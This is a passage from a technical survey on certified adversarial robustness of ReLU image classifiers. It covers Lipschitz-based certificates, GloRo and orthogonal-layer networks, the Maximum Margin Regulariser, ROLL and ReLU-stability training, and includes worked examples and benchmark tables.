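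The theorem assumes continuously differentiable outputs, which a ReLU network does not have. The same inequality still holds if L_j(R) is the largest slope in any linear region that the ball meets. The line from x to x + δ crosses only finitely many of these regions, and the margin is continuous along the line and affine on each piece, so its total change is the sum of the changes on the pieces. Hein and Andriushchenko make this adjustment in a footnote, but in their experiments they avoid the issue by replacing ReLU with a sharp softplus, log(1 + e^(10t))/10.

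The linear-region guarantee is the special case in which R equals the region distance. A larger R can certify a larger radius. In the small network, whose slope under l∞ never exceeds 3, it raises the certified radius at (1, 0.2) from 0.15 to 0.30, which is the true robust radius.

For a deep network, the hard part is computing L_j(R). Computing a ReLU network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so practical methods bound it from above.

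### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

Hein and Andriushchenko turned the denominator of their guarantee into a penalty:

(1/(nK²)) Σ_i Σ_{l,m} ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖₂²,

where i runs over the n training inputs, and l and m over the K classes. For each input, the inner sum equals 2K‖J‖_F² minus twice the squared length of the sum of the rows of the Jacobian J. So the penalty is a Jacobian penalty that ignores any slope common to all the outputs. That suits cross-entropy, which also stays the same if every output gains the same function.

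The penalty measures slopes only at the training inputs, so a small value does not guarantee robustness. Hein and Andriushchenko computed robustness certificates separately, for l2 perturbations of networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. Their attack, based on a linear approximation, gave an upper limit on each image's robust radius.

On MNIST, the penalty improved the certificates and the resistance to the attack, with test error similar to or lower than that of weight decay and dropout. For one handwritten 1, changing the decision took a perturbation of length 2.6 with the penalty, compared with 1.2 under weight decay and 1.1 under dropout. The results on CIFAR-10 were mixed, with no clear gain in the certificates. On German traffic signs, dropout gave higher accuracy and about the same resistance to the attack.

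They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, for which they had no certificates. Their attack needed perturbations two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout, and clean accuracy was slightly lower. This is weaker evidence than the MNIST certificates, since a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations. The penalty made training ten times slower.

### Multiplying the norms of the layers

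The fastest way to compute an upper bound on the global constant is to treat each layer separately. A layer with weight matrix W can multiply the distance between two inputs by at most the matrix norm ‖W‖. Under l2 this is the spectral norm, the largest singular value of W. Under l∞ it is the largest l1 norm of any row. ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so its constant is 1. The network's constant is therefore at most the product of its layers' norms.

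In the small network, the rows of the first layer are (2, 1) and (1, −1), with l1 norms 3 and 2, so the layer's l∞ norm is 3. The margin is one unit's output minus the other's, and this subtraction has norm 1 + 1 = 2. The product of the two norms is 6, which gives a certified radius of only 0.9/6 = 0.15.

The true constant is 3, so the product loses a factor of two, in two places:

- It allows both units to change at a rate of 3, although unit 2 can change only at a rate of 2. Using each row's own norm would give 3 + 2 = 5.
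- It lets one perturbation do its worst to both units at once. Lowering both inputs reduces z₁ as fast as possible but leaves z₂ unchanged. Raising x₁ and lowering x₂ increases z₂ as fast as possible, but it also increases z₁, which helps the correct class. No single direction achieves a combined rate above 3.

In a deep network, the same mismatch can occur between every pair of consecutive layers. The product is exact only if the change leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most, and no inactive unit blocks any of it. If the product overestimates the change by a factor of two at each layer, it overestimates it by a factor of about a thousand over ten layers.

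In random networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. In *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025) studied wide networks with L hidden layers, no offsets, and Gaussian weights of standard deviation √(2/N), where N is the width. They proved that the true l2 constant is of order √(d ln(eL)) with high probability, where d is the input dimension. Going from 10 to 20 hidden layers raises that expression by 10%, but it multiplies the product of spectral norms by about 33,000, because each added matrix has a spectral norm of about 2√2.

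To compute a spectral norm, most methods use power iteration:

1. Start from a random unit vector v.
2. Replace v by WᵀWv and rescale it to length 1.
3. Repeat, and take the length of Wv as the estimate.

For the small network's first layer, the estimates starting from (1, 0) are 2.236, 2.295 and 2.302, which approach the true value of 2.303 from below. Stopping early therefore gives a constant that is too small and a certified radius that is too large. Multiplying by √2 for the subtraction gives an l2 product of 3.26, compared with a true constant of √5 ≈ 2.24. The certified l2 radius is 0.28, compared with a true radius of 0.40. This loss is smaller than under l∞. Most work on layer products uses l2.

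### Units that cannot switch on

A local bound can be tighter because some units stay inactive throughout the ball of radius R around the input x. Hein and Andriushchenko derived such a bound for networks with a single hidden layer and l2 perturbations. A unit with weight vector u and pre-activation z at x stays inactive if z + R‖u‖₂ ≤ 0. Its ReLU then has zero slope, so the bound omits it. The bound sums the contributions of the remaining units in pairs, using the largest possible value for pairs that steepen the margin and the smallest for pairs that flatten it.

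The small network shows the benefit at another input, (0.6, 0.7). There z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = −0.6, so the margin is again 0.9. Under l∞, unit 2 cannot switch on within radius 0.30, because its input rises by at most 2 per unit of perturbation. Deleting it leaves one unit with norm 3 and an output weight of 1. The local product is therefore 3, which certifies 0.30, the exact distance at which the margin reaches zero. The global product still certifies only 0.15. (At (1, 0.2) this gains nothing, because both units are active.)

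In a deeper network, deleting the rows and columns of permanently inactive units from every weight matrix never raises the norms. Finding those units requires bounds, such as interval bounds, on every unit's input over the whole ball.

In Hein and Andriushchenko's experiments, the local certificates were better than the global ones for every regulariser and data set. With the cross-Lipschitz penalty, the global certificates averaged 21% of the local ones on MNIST and 17% on CIFAR-10. From these one-layer results they concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks. Their conclusion holds for networks trained without regard to the constant, but later work showed that training can make a global bound useful.

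### Penalising or fixing the layer norms

The layer product depends only on the weights, not on which units are active, so its gradient with respect to the weights is unaffected by ReLU's missing second derivative, which undermines penalties on the input gradient. The simplest scheme estimates the product K by power iteration and adds λg(K) to the loss, where g is an increasing function. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) uses this scheme.

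Spectral normalisation goes further and divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm during training, which limits the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1 once the norm estimate is accurate. However, it controls only the largest singular value. If the others are small, the layer shrinks its input in most directions without improving the certificate.

Parseval networks instead push all the singular values towards 1, using the penalty

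(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖_F²

for each layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both ½, replaces W by W(3I − WᵀW)/2. This changes every singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. The step is identical to one step of the Björck algorithm, an established method for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. But training takes only a few such steps between updates, and the classification loss pulls the weights away again. The layers end up only nearly orthogonal, so a certificate needs the actual norms, computed after training.

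Many later methods build the constraint into the layer. They compute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained parameters, or update the weights so that they stay orthogonal.

### Lipschitz-margin training and GloRo networks

To make a network robust, training has to raise the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant. A small constant is not enough, because scaling down the outputs shrinks the constant and the margin in the same proportion.

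Lipschitz-margin training adds √2·εK to every output except the correct one before computing the loss, where K bounds the l2 constant of the whole output vector. If the outputs change by a vector of length at most εK, the gap between two of them changes by at most √2·εK. An input that is still classified correctly after this handicap is therefore robust at radius ε. Under l∞ the factor is 2 instead of √2. (Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, print the l∞ condition as a margin above Kε/2. It should be 2Kε. For the small network, with K = 3, the printed version would certify 0.60, twice the true radius.)

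Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, use an extra class instead. Their GloRo networks work as follows:

1. Compute the class outputs and find the predicted class j.
2. For every other class i, add εK_ij to its output, where K_ij is a global bound on the slope of f_j − f_i.
3. Append the largest of these sums as the output of a new class, "not robust".
4. Apply ordinary cross-entropy to all the outputs, with the new class never the right answer.

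If class j still has the largest output, its margin over every other class is larger than the perturbation can remove, so the prediction is certified. In the small network at (1, 0.2), the outputs are 1.2 and 0.3. With ε = 0.10 and the product bound of 6, the new class has output 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, which is below 1.2, so the prediction is certified. With ε = 0.20, the new class has output 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, so the prediction is not certified, although the decision is safe at that radius.

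Unlike Lipschitz-margin training, this doesn't handicap classes whose boundaries are far from the input. Leino and colleagues got even better results by adding to the ordinary loss a weighted term that penalises disagreement between the predictions with and without the extra class.

They also answered the objection to global constants. Hein and Andriushchenko had argued that an ideal robust classifier is nearly constant over large regions and changes sharply between them, so that a global constant reflects only the sharp transitions. Leino and colleagues proved that such transitions are unnecessary. If local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then some other function with the same decisions on those points certifies all of them with its global constant. For two classes, the proof runs like this:

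- Two certified points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, since otherwise their balls would share a point with two different decisions.
- Give every input in the space the label of its nearest certified point. Each certified point is then more than ε from the resulting decision boundary.
- Let g be the distance to that boundary, with a positive sign for one class and a negative sign for the other. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its absolute value exceeds ε at every certified point.

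The theorem does not guarantee that training finds such a function, or that the layer product is tight for it. The experiments suggest that training partly achieves this. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had a product bound of around ten million, while the GloRo network's was 15.8. A search found a true slope of 11.0 somewhere in the GloRo network, which is 70% of the bound. The slope found was 83% of the bound on MNIST but only 47% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Slopes near the test images were lower, averaging at least 3.7 on CIFAR-10, so local bounds might certify more images.

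At an l2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the GloRo network had 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy. BCP, which trains against local Lipschitz bounds, had 65.7% and 51.3%. A training epoch took 6.9 seconds for GloRo and 47.5 for BCP, though GloRo needed 800 epochs and BCP 200. Because the global constant is the same for every input, certifying all 10,000 test images took 0.4 seconds. Leino and colleagues did not evaluate l∞ certificates because they had found the layer product loose in that norm.

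The certificates are valid only if the computed constant is a true upper bound. During training, a few steps of power iteration are enough, but the final constant must come from a converged computation or a method that approaches the norm from above. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of GloRo's reference implementation that found exploitable errors. One demonstration network had certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, yet attacks found more adversarial examples within that radius than the certificates allowed. Rounding errors can also invalidate certificates that are correct in exact arithmetic, as Murray (2026) showed by constructing such networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*.

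### What norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent

Forcing every layer's norm down to 1 makes the product bound 1, but it also limits what a ReLU network can compute. For example, a ReLU network can compute the absolute value |t|, whose slope is never steeper than 1, as ReLU(t) + ReLU(−t). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, so its spectral norm is √2. The output layer also has norm √2, so the product is 2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 leaves |t|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

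Huster, Chiang and Chadha raised this problem in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) and proved that ReLU networks with l∞ norm constraints cannot approximate the absolute value. Anil and colleagues proved a related theorem for l2, which states that a ReLU network is linear if every weight matrix has spectral norm at most 1 and the gradient of the output has length 1 almost everywhere.

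Backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a vector back through the layers. No weight matrix can lengthen the vector, and each inactive unit sets one entry to zero, which shortens it unless that entry was already zero. The vector can therefore keep length 1 only if every unit that affects the output is active almost everywhere, which leaves the network with no nonlinearity.

Anil and colleagues also saw the trade-off in training. They limited MNIST networks to a Lipschitz constant of 10, and with ReLU the steepest slopes at the training data were close to 8. As they tightened the limit, more units stayed active on every training image, up to about 10% in the worst case, and so acted linearly on that data.

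Their remedy is to change the activation. MaxMin, also called MinMax, sorts the units in pairs, larger value first. It only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. It can also represent the absolute value within the norm constraint. A first linear layer maps t to the pair t/√2 and −t/√2, which MaxMin sorts into |t|/√2 and −|t|/√2. A second linear layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |t|. Both linear layers have norm 1. GroupSort generalises MaxMin to larger groups. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with l∞ constraints on all layers after the first can approximate every scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1. They left the case of spectral norm constraints open.

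ReLU and MaxMin networks were trained to approximate cone-shaped functions of slope 1, a task with a best possible score of 1. In 128 dimensions, seven-layer networks scored 0.60 with ReLU and 0.95 with MaxMin. In 512 dimensions, they scored 0.49 with ReLU and 0.88 with MaxMin.

The limitation comes from the layer-wise constraint and not from ReLU alone. Since max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b), one can rewrite any MaxMin network as a ReLU network that computes the same function. The rewritten network has the same true Lipschitz constant but may have a larger layer product.

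Residual layers offer a way to keep ReLU. The CPL layer computes

x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b) / ‖W‖₂².

While the activation pattern is fixed, the residual layer x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)/‖W‖₂² has Jacobian I − 2WᵀSW/‖W‖₂², where S marks the active units. The eigenvalues of WᵀSW/‖W‖₂² lie between 0 and 1, so those of the Jacobian lie between −1 and 1, and the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes −|x|, which an ordinary norm-constrained ReLU network cannot produce. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that ReLU networks built from residual layers of this general kind can approximate any scalar function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a closed, bounded set.

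### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) collected the l2 results of leading Lipschitz-based methods and improved on most of them. The last three columns give certified accuracy at each radius. "Extra data" means additional training images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network | Extra data | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL XL | no | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
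| SLL X-Large | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| AOL Large | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million weights | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| Lipschitz penalty in the loss | yes | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| BRONet | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 512 million weights | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

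Extra training data raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points at the smallest radius and 12 points at the largest. BRONet fixes the Lipschitz constant through its orthogonal layers. Penalising the constant instead, with the same kind of data, gave certified accuracy within 0.4 points of BRONet's at every radius. The choice between penalising the constant and fixing it therefore seems to matter less than the training data.

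These radii are small compared with those in the usual l∞ threat model. An l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.65/255 on CIFAR-10, because a perturbation's l2 norm can be √3,072 times its l∞ norm. The certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with accuracies under l∞ attacks of radius 8/255.

The leading model, LipNeXt, does not use ReLU. It keeps its weight matrices orthogonal throughout training and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels in each block, leaving the rest unchanged. CPL and SLL use ReLU inside residual layers. Without extra training data, their certified accuracy at 36/255 is more than eight points below LipNeXt's, although SLL is ahead at 108/255. The networks also differ in many other ways, so this gap does not isolate the effect of ReLU. Replacing LipNeXt's activation with MinMax lowered its certified accuracy at 36/255 by only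 half a point, but Hu and colleagues did not test ReLU in the same network.

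## Moving the boundaries of linear regions away from the data

Without needing a Lipschitz bound, the linear-region guarantee certifies that a decision is unchanged by perturbations up to the smaller of the region distance d_R and the decision distance d_D. In an ordinary network, d_R is so small that the guarantee is nearly useless, but both distances depend on the weights, so training can increase them.

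### The Maximum Margin Regulariser

Croce and colleagues do this with the Maximum Margin Regulariser (MMR). For a training input x, the penalty is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_R/γ_R) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where γ_R and γ_D are positive thresholds. Each term shrinks as its distance grows and reaches zero at the threshold, so training stops pushing on a boundary that is already far enough away. For a misclassified input d_D is negative, which makes its term larger than 1. The sign matters, because a penalty on the absolute distance would push misclassified inputs deeper into the wrong class.

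At the point (1, 0.2) in the small network, the l∞ region distance is 0.15 and the decision distance is 0.30. With both thresholds at 0.3, the region term is 1 − 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 and the decision term is 1 − 0.30/0.3 = 0, so the penalty of 0.5 comes entirely from the region term.

Multiplying the class outputs by ten changes neither distance, so a network can't lower the MMR penalty by rescaling its outputs, as it can with a gradient penalty. Backpropagation can also compute which way to move a region boundary. If the input of unit 1 is 2x₁ + x₂ − b, the distance from (1, 0.2) to its hyperplane is |2.2 − b|/3, which changes steadily with b. A gradient penalty at the same input is a step function of b, so its derivative doesn't show which way to move the boundary. MMR has part of the same problem in deeper layers, because the slope in the denominator of each distance still jumps when an earlier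 unit switches on or off.

In practice Croce and colleagues average over several hyperplanes:

(1/k_R) Σ max(0, 1 − d_R,i/γ_R) + (1/k_D) Σ max(0, 1 − d_D,i/γ_D).

Here d_R,i is the distance to the i-th nearest unit hyperplane, and d_D,i is the distance to the i-th nearest decision hyperplane. The sums run over the k_R nearest unit hyperplanes and the k_D nearest decision hyperplanes. In the small network with k_R = 2, unit 1's hyperplane is already 0.40 away and contributes nothing, so the region term is 0.25. Using many hyperplanes speeds up training, because each update moves more of them. It also helps verifiers that search beyond the input's own region.

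To stabilise training, Croce and colleagues reduced k_R linearly from 10% of all hidden units to 2% during training, and raised the penalty's weight λ from a tenth of its final value to its full value over the first ten of 100 epochs. The decision term covered all the rival classes throughout. They chose the thresholds γ_R and γ_D by grid search, and the best values were equal and usually 1.5 to 2 times the radius ε they wanted to certify. Setting γ_D below γ_R gives more inputs whose robust radius is known exactly, since the exact case requires d_D ≤ d_R.

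### A larger guarantee can hide a smaller radius

Lowering the penalty does not always make a network more robust. Suppose training changes the constant in unit 2's input from −0.5 to −0.2. At (1, 0.2), z₂ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the distance to the unit's hyperplane grows from 0.15 to 0.30, and the region term falls to zero. But ReLU(z₂) is also the output of the rival class, so the margin falls from 0.9 to 0.6, and the decision distance and the true radius both fall from 0.30 to 0.20. The penalty still drops from 0.5 to 0.33, and the guaranteed radius grows from 0.15 to 0.20.

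If training also halves the weight from unit 2 to the rival's output, the margin returns to 0.9 and the decision distance to 0.30, and the penalty reaches zero. The network is then exactly as robust at this input as it was at the start, but the guarantee now covers the whole radius instead of half of it.

### The experiments of 2019

Croce and colleagues tested MMR on small networks, including one with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. They compared it with adversarial training and with a method by Wong and Kolter, which trains on a computed upper bound on the worst-case loss. To certify the networks, they used Wong and Kolter's bounds and a mixed-integer program, a complete verifier that describes the network by linear constraints and a binary variable for each unstable unit. They gave the program two minutes per image.

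These are the results for the convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255. The last two columns come from the first 1,000 test images.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.4% | 9.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 73.0% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| Wong and Kolter | 61.1% | 53.4% | 52.0% |
| MMR | 65.4% | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 64.6% | 52.1% | 45.8% |

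MMR alone had more than three times the certified accuracy of adversarial training, but lower attacked accuracy. Combining MMR with adversarial training brought attacked accuracy close to that of Wong and Kolter's network. Their network was probably the most robust of the five, since its certified accuracy nearly equalled the highest attacked accuracy among the other four, but its clean accuracy was 3.5 points lower than the combination's.

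MMR did better on easier images. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the combined method certified 96.4% of images, compared with 95.6% for Wong and Kolter and none for adversarial training alone. On Fashion-MNIST, it certified 69.3% of images with 85.5% clean accuracy, while Wong and Kolter's network certified 67.6% with 78.3% clean accuracy.

Under l2, Wong and Kolter's method certified more images on every data set except German traffic signs. That comparison favours their method, because the mixed-integer program was too slow for l2 and the certificates came only from the bounds that their method optimises during training. The cross-Lipschitz penalty did almost as well on MNIST. At an l2 radius of 0.3, a network with one hidden layer had 92.8% certified accuracy with that penalty, 93.6% with MMR and adversarial training, and 94.8% with Wong and Kolter's method.

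Verifying 1,000 MNIST images at radius 0.1 with the mixed-integer program took almost 2,000 minutes on the ordinarily trained network, so nearly every image must have reached the two-minute limit. With MMR, verification took between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on λ, and the program settled at least 99.3% of the images. The true speed-up was larger, because the time limit capped the ordinary network's total. Raising λ helped only up to 2; at 3, the network was less robust and took longer to verify.

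### What the region term contributes

To test whether the region term was necessary, Croce and colleagues trained networks with the decision term alone and compared them with networks of similar test error trained with the full penalty. The table gives average l2 radii over 1,000 test images. The proved radius comes from Wong and Kolter's bounds, and the attack radius is the size of the smallest successful perturbation an attack found.

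| Test set and hidden layers | Proved, full MMR | Proved, decision term only | Attack, full MMR | Attack, decision term only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.48 | 1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 1.18 | 1.15 |

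The region term raised the proved radius in every network, by a factor of 1.4 to 5. Its effect on the attack radius was mixed, and on Fashion-MNIST with one hidden layer the attack succeeded with much smaller perturbations. As in the small network, moving the region boundaries away from the data mainly makes robustness easier to prove.

The certificates in these experiments came from Wong and Kolter's bounds, which were usually stronger than the linear-region guarantee. For the MNIST network with one hidden layer, the guarantee averaged 0.22, or 0.29 after checking neighbouring regions, compared with 0.69 for Wong and Kolter's bounds. On traffic signs, all three figures were 0.69.

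With MMR, Croce and colleagues could establish the exact l2 radius for 99.97% of test images in the traffic-sign network with one hidden layer and for 94.86% in the one with ten. The network with one hidden layer was also slightly more accurate than the same network with ordinary training. The share of images with an exact radius was about 10% on Fashion-MNIST and at most 0.2% on MNIST, and it never exceeded 0.09% in convolutional networks. The convolutional networks have more hidden units, whose hyperplanes must all be at least as far from the image as the decision boundary for the radius to be exact. Exact radii make it possible to measure how much an attack overestimates robustness.

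### Guarantees in several norms at once

A network can be certifiably robust in one norm but not in another. In later experiments by Croce and Hein, Wong and Kolter's CIFAR-10 network had 52% certified accuracy under l∞ at radius 2/255, but 0% under l1 at radius 2. Croce and Hein therefore extended MMR to MMR-Universal, which protects against perturbations in all l_p norms with p ≥ 1.

The penalty contains only l1 and l∞ distances. These are enough because, inside a linear region, a guarantee that holds on an l1 ball and an l∞ ball also holds on their convex hull, which contains an lp ball for every p between 1 and ∞.

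The radii of those balls follow from dual norms. Scale the affine function that holds at x so that its margin there is 1, and let v be its gradient. Safety on the l1 ball of radius ρ₁ means that no entry of v exceeds 1/ρ₁ in absolute value. Safety on the l∞ ball of radius ρ_∞ means that the absolute values of the entries sum to at most 1/ρ_∞. Under an l_p norm the distance to the decision boundary is 1/‖v‖_q, so the worst case is the v with the largest l_q norm that satisfies both limits. It concentrates the weight on as few entries as possible. If k is the whole part of ρ₁/ρ_∞ and α the remainder, then k entries equal 1/ρ₁ and one more equals α/ρ₁. The guaranteed radius is therefore

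ρ₁ / (k + α^q)^(1/q).

Croce and Hein prove this formula by examining the faces of the convex hull. It holds when neither ball contains the other. The same argument applies to the hyperplanes of the hidden units, so the formula bounds the network's robust radius when ρ₁ and ρ_∞ are each set to the smaller of the region distance and the decision distance in the corresponding norm.

For CIFAR-10 they used ρ₁ = 2 and ρ_∞ = 2/255. The ratio ρ₁/ρ_∞ is 255, so the worst v has 255 entries of 0.5, and the guaranteed l2 radius is 2/√255 ≈ 0.125. Without the convex hull, the two balls guarantee an l2 radius of only 0.037. The advantage of using the convex hull grows with the input dimension and can reach a factor of about 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

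MMR-Universal applies the hinge terms under both the l1 and l∞ norms, with a separate weight and threshold for each. The best thresholds were usually one to two times the radius to be certified, and k_R fell from 20% to 5% of the hidden units. On CIFAR-10, the l1 terms had weight 1 and the l∞ terms had weight 6.

Croce and Hein then counted an image as certified only if they could prove it safe in all three of an l1, an l2 and an l∞ ball. The respective radii were 2, 0.1 and 2/255 for CIFAR-10; 3, 0.2 and 4/255 for traffic signs; and 1, 0.3 and 0.1 for the other two datasets.

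| Test set | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Best certified among other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.0% | 87.6% | 79.2% | 0.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 81.4% | 56.5% | 47.1% | 13.2% |
| Traffic signs | 84.0% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 53.0% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 2.0% |

MMR-Universal's large lead in certified accuracy is partly due to the choice of comparisons, since all the other provable methods were trained for a single norm. Its results under attack were less impressive. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training against all three norms had 42.9% attacked accuracy and 64.6% clean accuracy, but no certified images. MMR-Universal therefore gives far better provable guarantees, but its network may be less robust than those it was compared with, at least on CIFAR-10. Croce and Hein understate the loss of clean accuracy by calling it slight, since on CIFAR-10 MMR-Universal scored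 6 to 12 points lower than the other provable methods.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) pursues the same goal with a certified training method called CURE (unrelated to the curvature penalty of that name). It points out that the error on a union of two balls ranges from the larger of the two individual errors, if the same inputs are vulnerable in both, to their sum, if the vulnerable inputs are entirely different. MMR-Universal's certificates on CIFAR-10 are close to the case where the same inputs are vulnerable, with 36.6% certified under l1, 36.2% under l∞ and 35.4% under all three norms together.

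### ROLL and stable derivatives

Lee and colleagues' penalty, ROLL (robust local linearity), enlarges linear regions to keep a network's derivatives stable. They did not design it as a defence.

The direct approach would subtract a multiple of the region distance from the loss. Lee and colleagues found that objective hard to optimise, because it depends on a single unit at each input and divides by a gradient norm that can approach zero. ROLL instead averages

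‖v_j‖₂² + C max(0, 1 − |z_j|)

over the hidden units, where z_j is the unit's input, v_j its gradient and C a constant. Once |z_j| is at least 1, the distance to the unit's hyperplane is at least 1/‖v_j‖₂, so shrinking the gradient enlarges the region. Without the hinge term, training could shrink z_j and v_j together and leave the distance unchanged. The average can cover only the units with the highest penalties, but using all of them made the results less sensitive to the settings.

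Averaging over all units also makes sampling possible. The squared norm ‖v_j‖₂² is a sum over input dimensions, so a few randomly chosen dimensions give an unbiased estimate of the whole penalty. On MNIST, a training step that sampled three dimensions was about nine times as fast as one with the exact penalty, and took a little over twice as long as an ordinary step. Accuracy and region sizes were comparable to those with the exact penalty.

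ROLL raised the median l2 region distance on MNIST from about 0.0006 to 0.0092 with no loss of accuracy, and to 0.030 with a loss of one percentage point. In the less accurate network, some regions contained several test images, including similar-looking digits with different labels, such as 1 and 7. But 0.030 is only a tenth of the l2 radius at which Croce and colleagues certified their MNIST networks. ROLL's penalty also does not use the labels and has no decision term, so it does not push the decision boundary away from the data.

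The effect was smaller in a large network. Lee and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on Caltech-256, sampling 360 of about 270,000 input dimensions. They searched for the largest change in the gradient around each test image. ROLL reduced the median of these changes by only 6%, though it reduced the highest by 29%, and accuracy stayed the same.

### Penalising unstable units

In the first hidden layer, a unit is stable exactly when its hyperplane is farther than ε from the input, so pushing hyperplanes away and making units stable are the same thing. They differ in deeper layers because MMR uses the slope at the input, and a deep unit's hyperplane can bend or move as soon as an earlier unit switches. Bounds that hold on the whole perturbation set avoid this problem.

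Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, penalised instability using such bounds. If l and u are lower and upper bounds on a unit's input, the unit can be unstable only if l < 0 < u, which makes the product lu negative. Their ReLU-stability loss adds

−tanh(1 + lu)

for every hidden unit. It approaches 1 when the bounds lie far on either side of zero and −1 when they lie far on the same side. A direct count of unstable units would have no useful gradient, and this function is a smooth substitute.

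In the small network at (1, 0.2) and radius 0.20, the bounds are 0.6 and 1.8 for unit 1, and −0.1 and 0.7 for unit 2. The losses are −0.97 for unit 1, which is stable, and −0.73 for unit 2, which is unstable.

Xiao and colleagues computed the bounds by interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network layer by layer. The bounds are valid but too wide, because the method ignores how units depend on one another. Suppose two units receive t + 2 and 2 − t, where t is between 0 and 1, and the next layer adds their outputs. Simple interval arithmetic puts the sum between 3 and 5, although it is always 4. Their improved version gives the exact value, because both units are always active and it can merge the two layers into one affine map. In one MNIST network trained with the loss, the third layer had 14.7 unstable units on average. The improved version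 gave a count of 19.0 and the simple one 33.5. Both versions find every unstable unit, but they also count some stable ones as unstable, and the loss then penalises those too. The improved version needs more memory, so Xiao and colleagues used the simple one for their larger networks.

### Sparse weights and faster proofs

Non-zero weights slow a verifier down, as unstable units do, because each one adds to the linear constraints the verifier has to handle. Xiao and colleagues therefore first made the weights sparse by adding an l1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.00002 and then setting every weight smaller than 0.001 to zero. They also simplified units that rarely changed state on the training images, removing those active on fewer than 10% of the images and removing the ReLU from those inactive on fewer than 10%, which made them linear.

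The table shows how each step affected an adversarially trained convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.1. Each row adds one step to those above it.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Certified | Unstable units | Solve time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 95.04% | 19.00% | 1,518 | 2,970 s |
| l1 penalty on the weights | 99.00% | 95.25% | 82.17% | 505 | 22.0 s |
| Small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 95.38% | 89.13% | 503 | 11.7 s |
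| Rarely switching units simplified | 98.94% | 95.12% | 91.58% | 278 | 6.4 s |
| ReLU-stability loss | 98.68% | 95.13% | 94.33% | 101 | 0.5 s |

(The verifier had an hour per image in the first row and only the first 100 images to check. In the other rows it had two minutes per image and checked all 10,000.)

Accuracy under attack barely changed, while certified accuracy rose from 19% to 94%. The original network may have been just as robust as the final one, but the verifier could not prove it in the time allowed. The plain l1 penalty accounts for most of the gain. Setting small weights to zero nearly halved the solve time with almost no change in the number of unstable units, so sparsity itself speeds up verification. Sparse weights may also explain part of MMR's speed-up, since Croce and colleagues found that MMR produced sparse convolutional filters in both layers.

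The 4- to 13-fold speed-up reported for the stability loss on MNIST counts only solver time. Before solving, the verifier must compute bounds and build the program for each image, which took 9.6 seconds without the loss and 5.0 seconds with it for the network above. The total time per image therefore fell from about 16 seconds to 5.5, roughly a factor of three.

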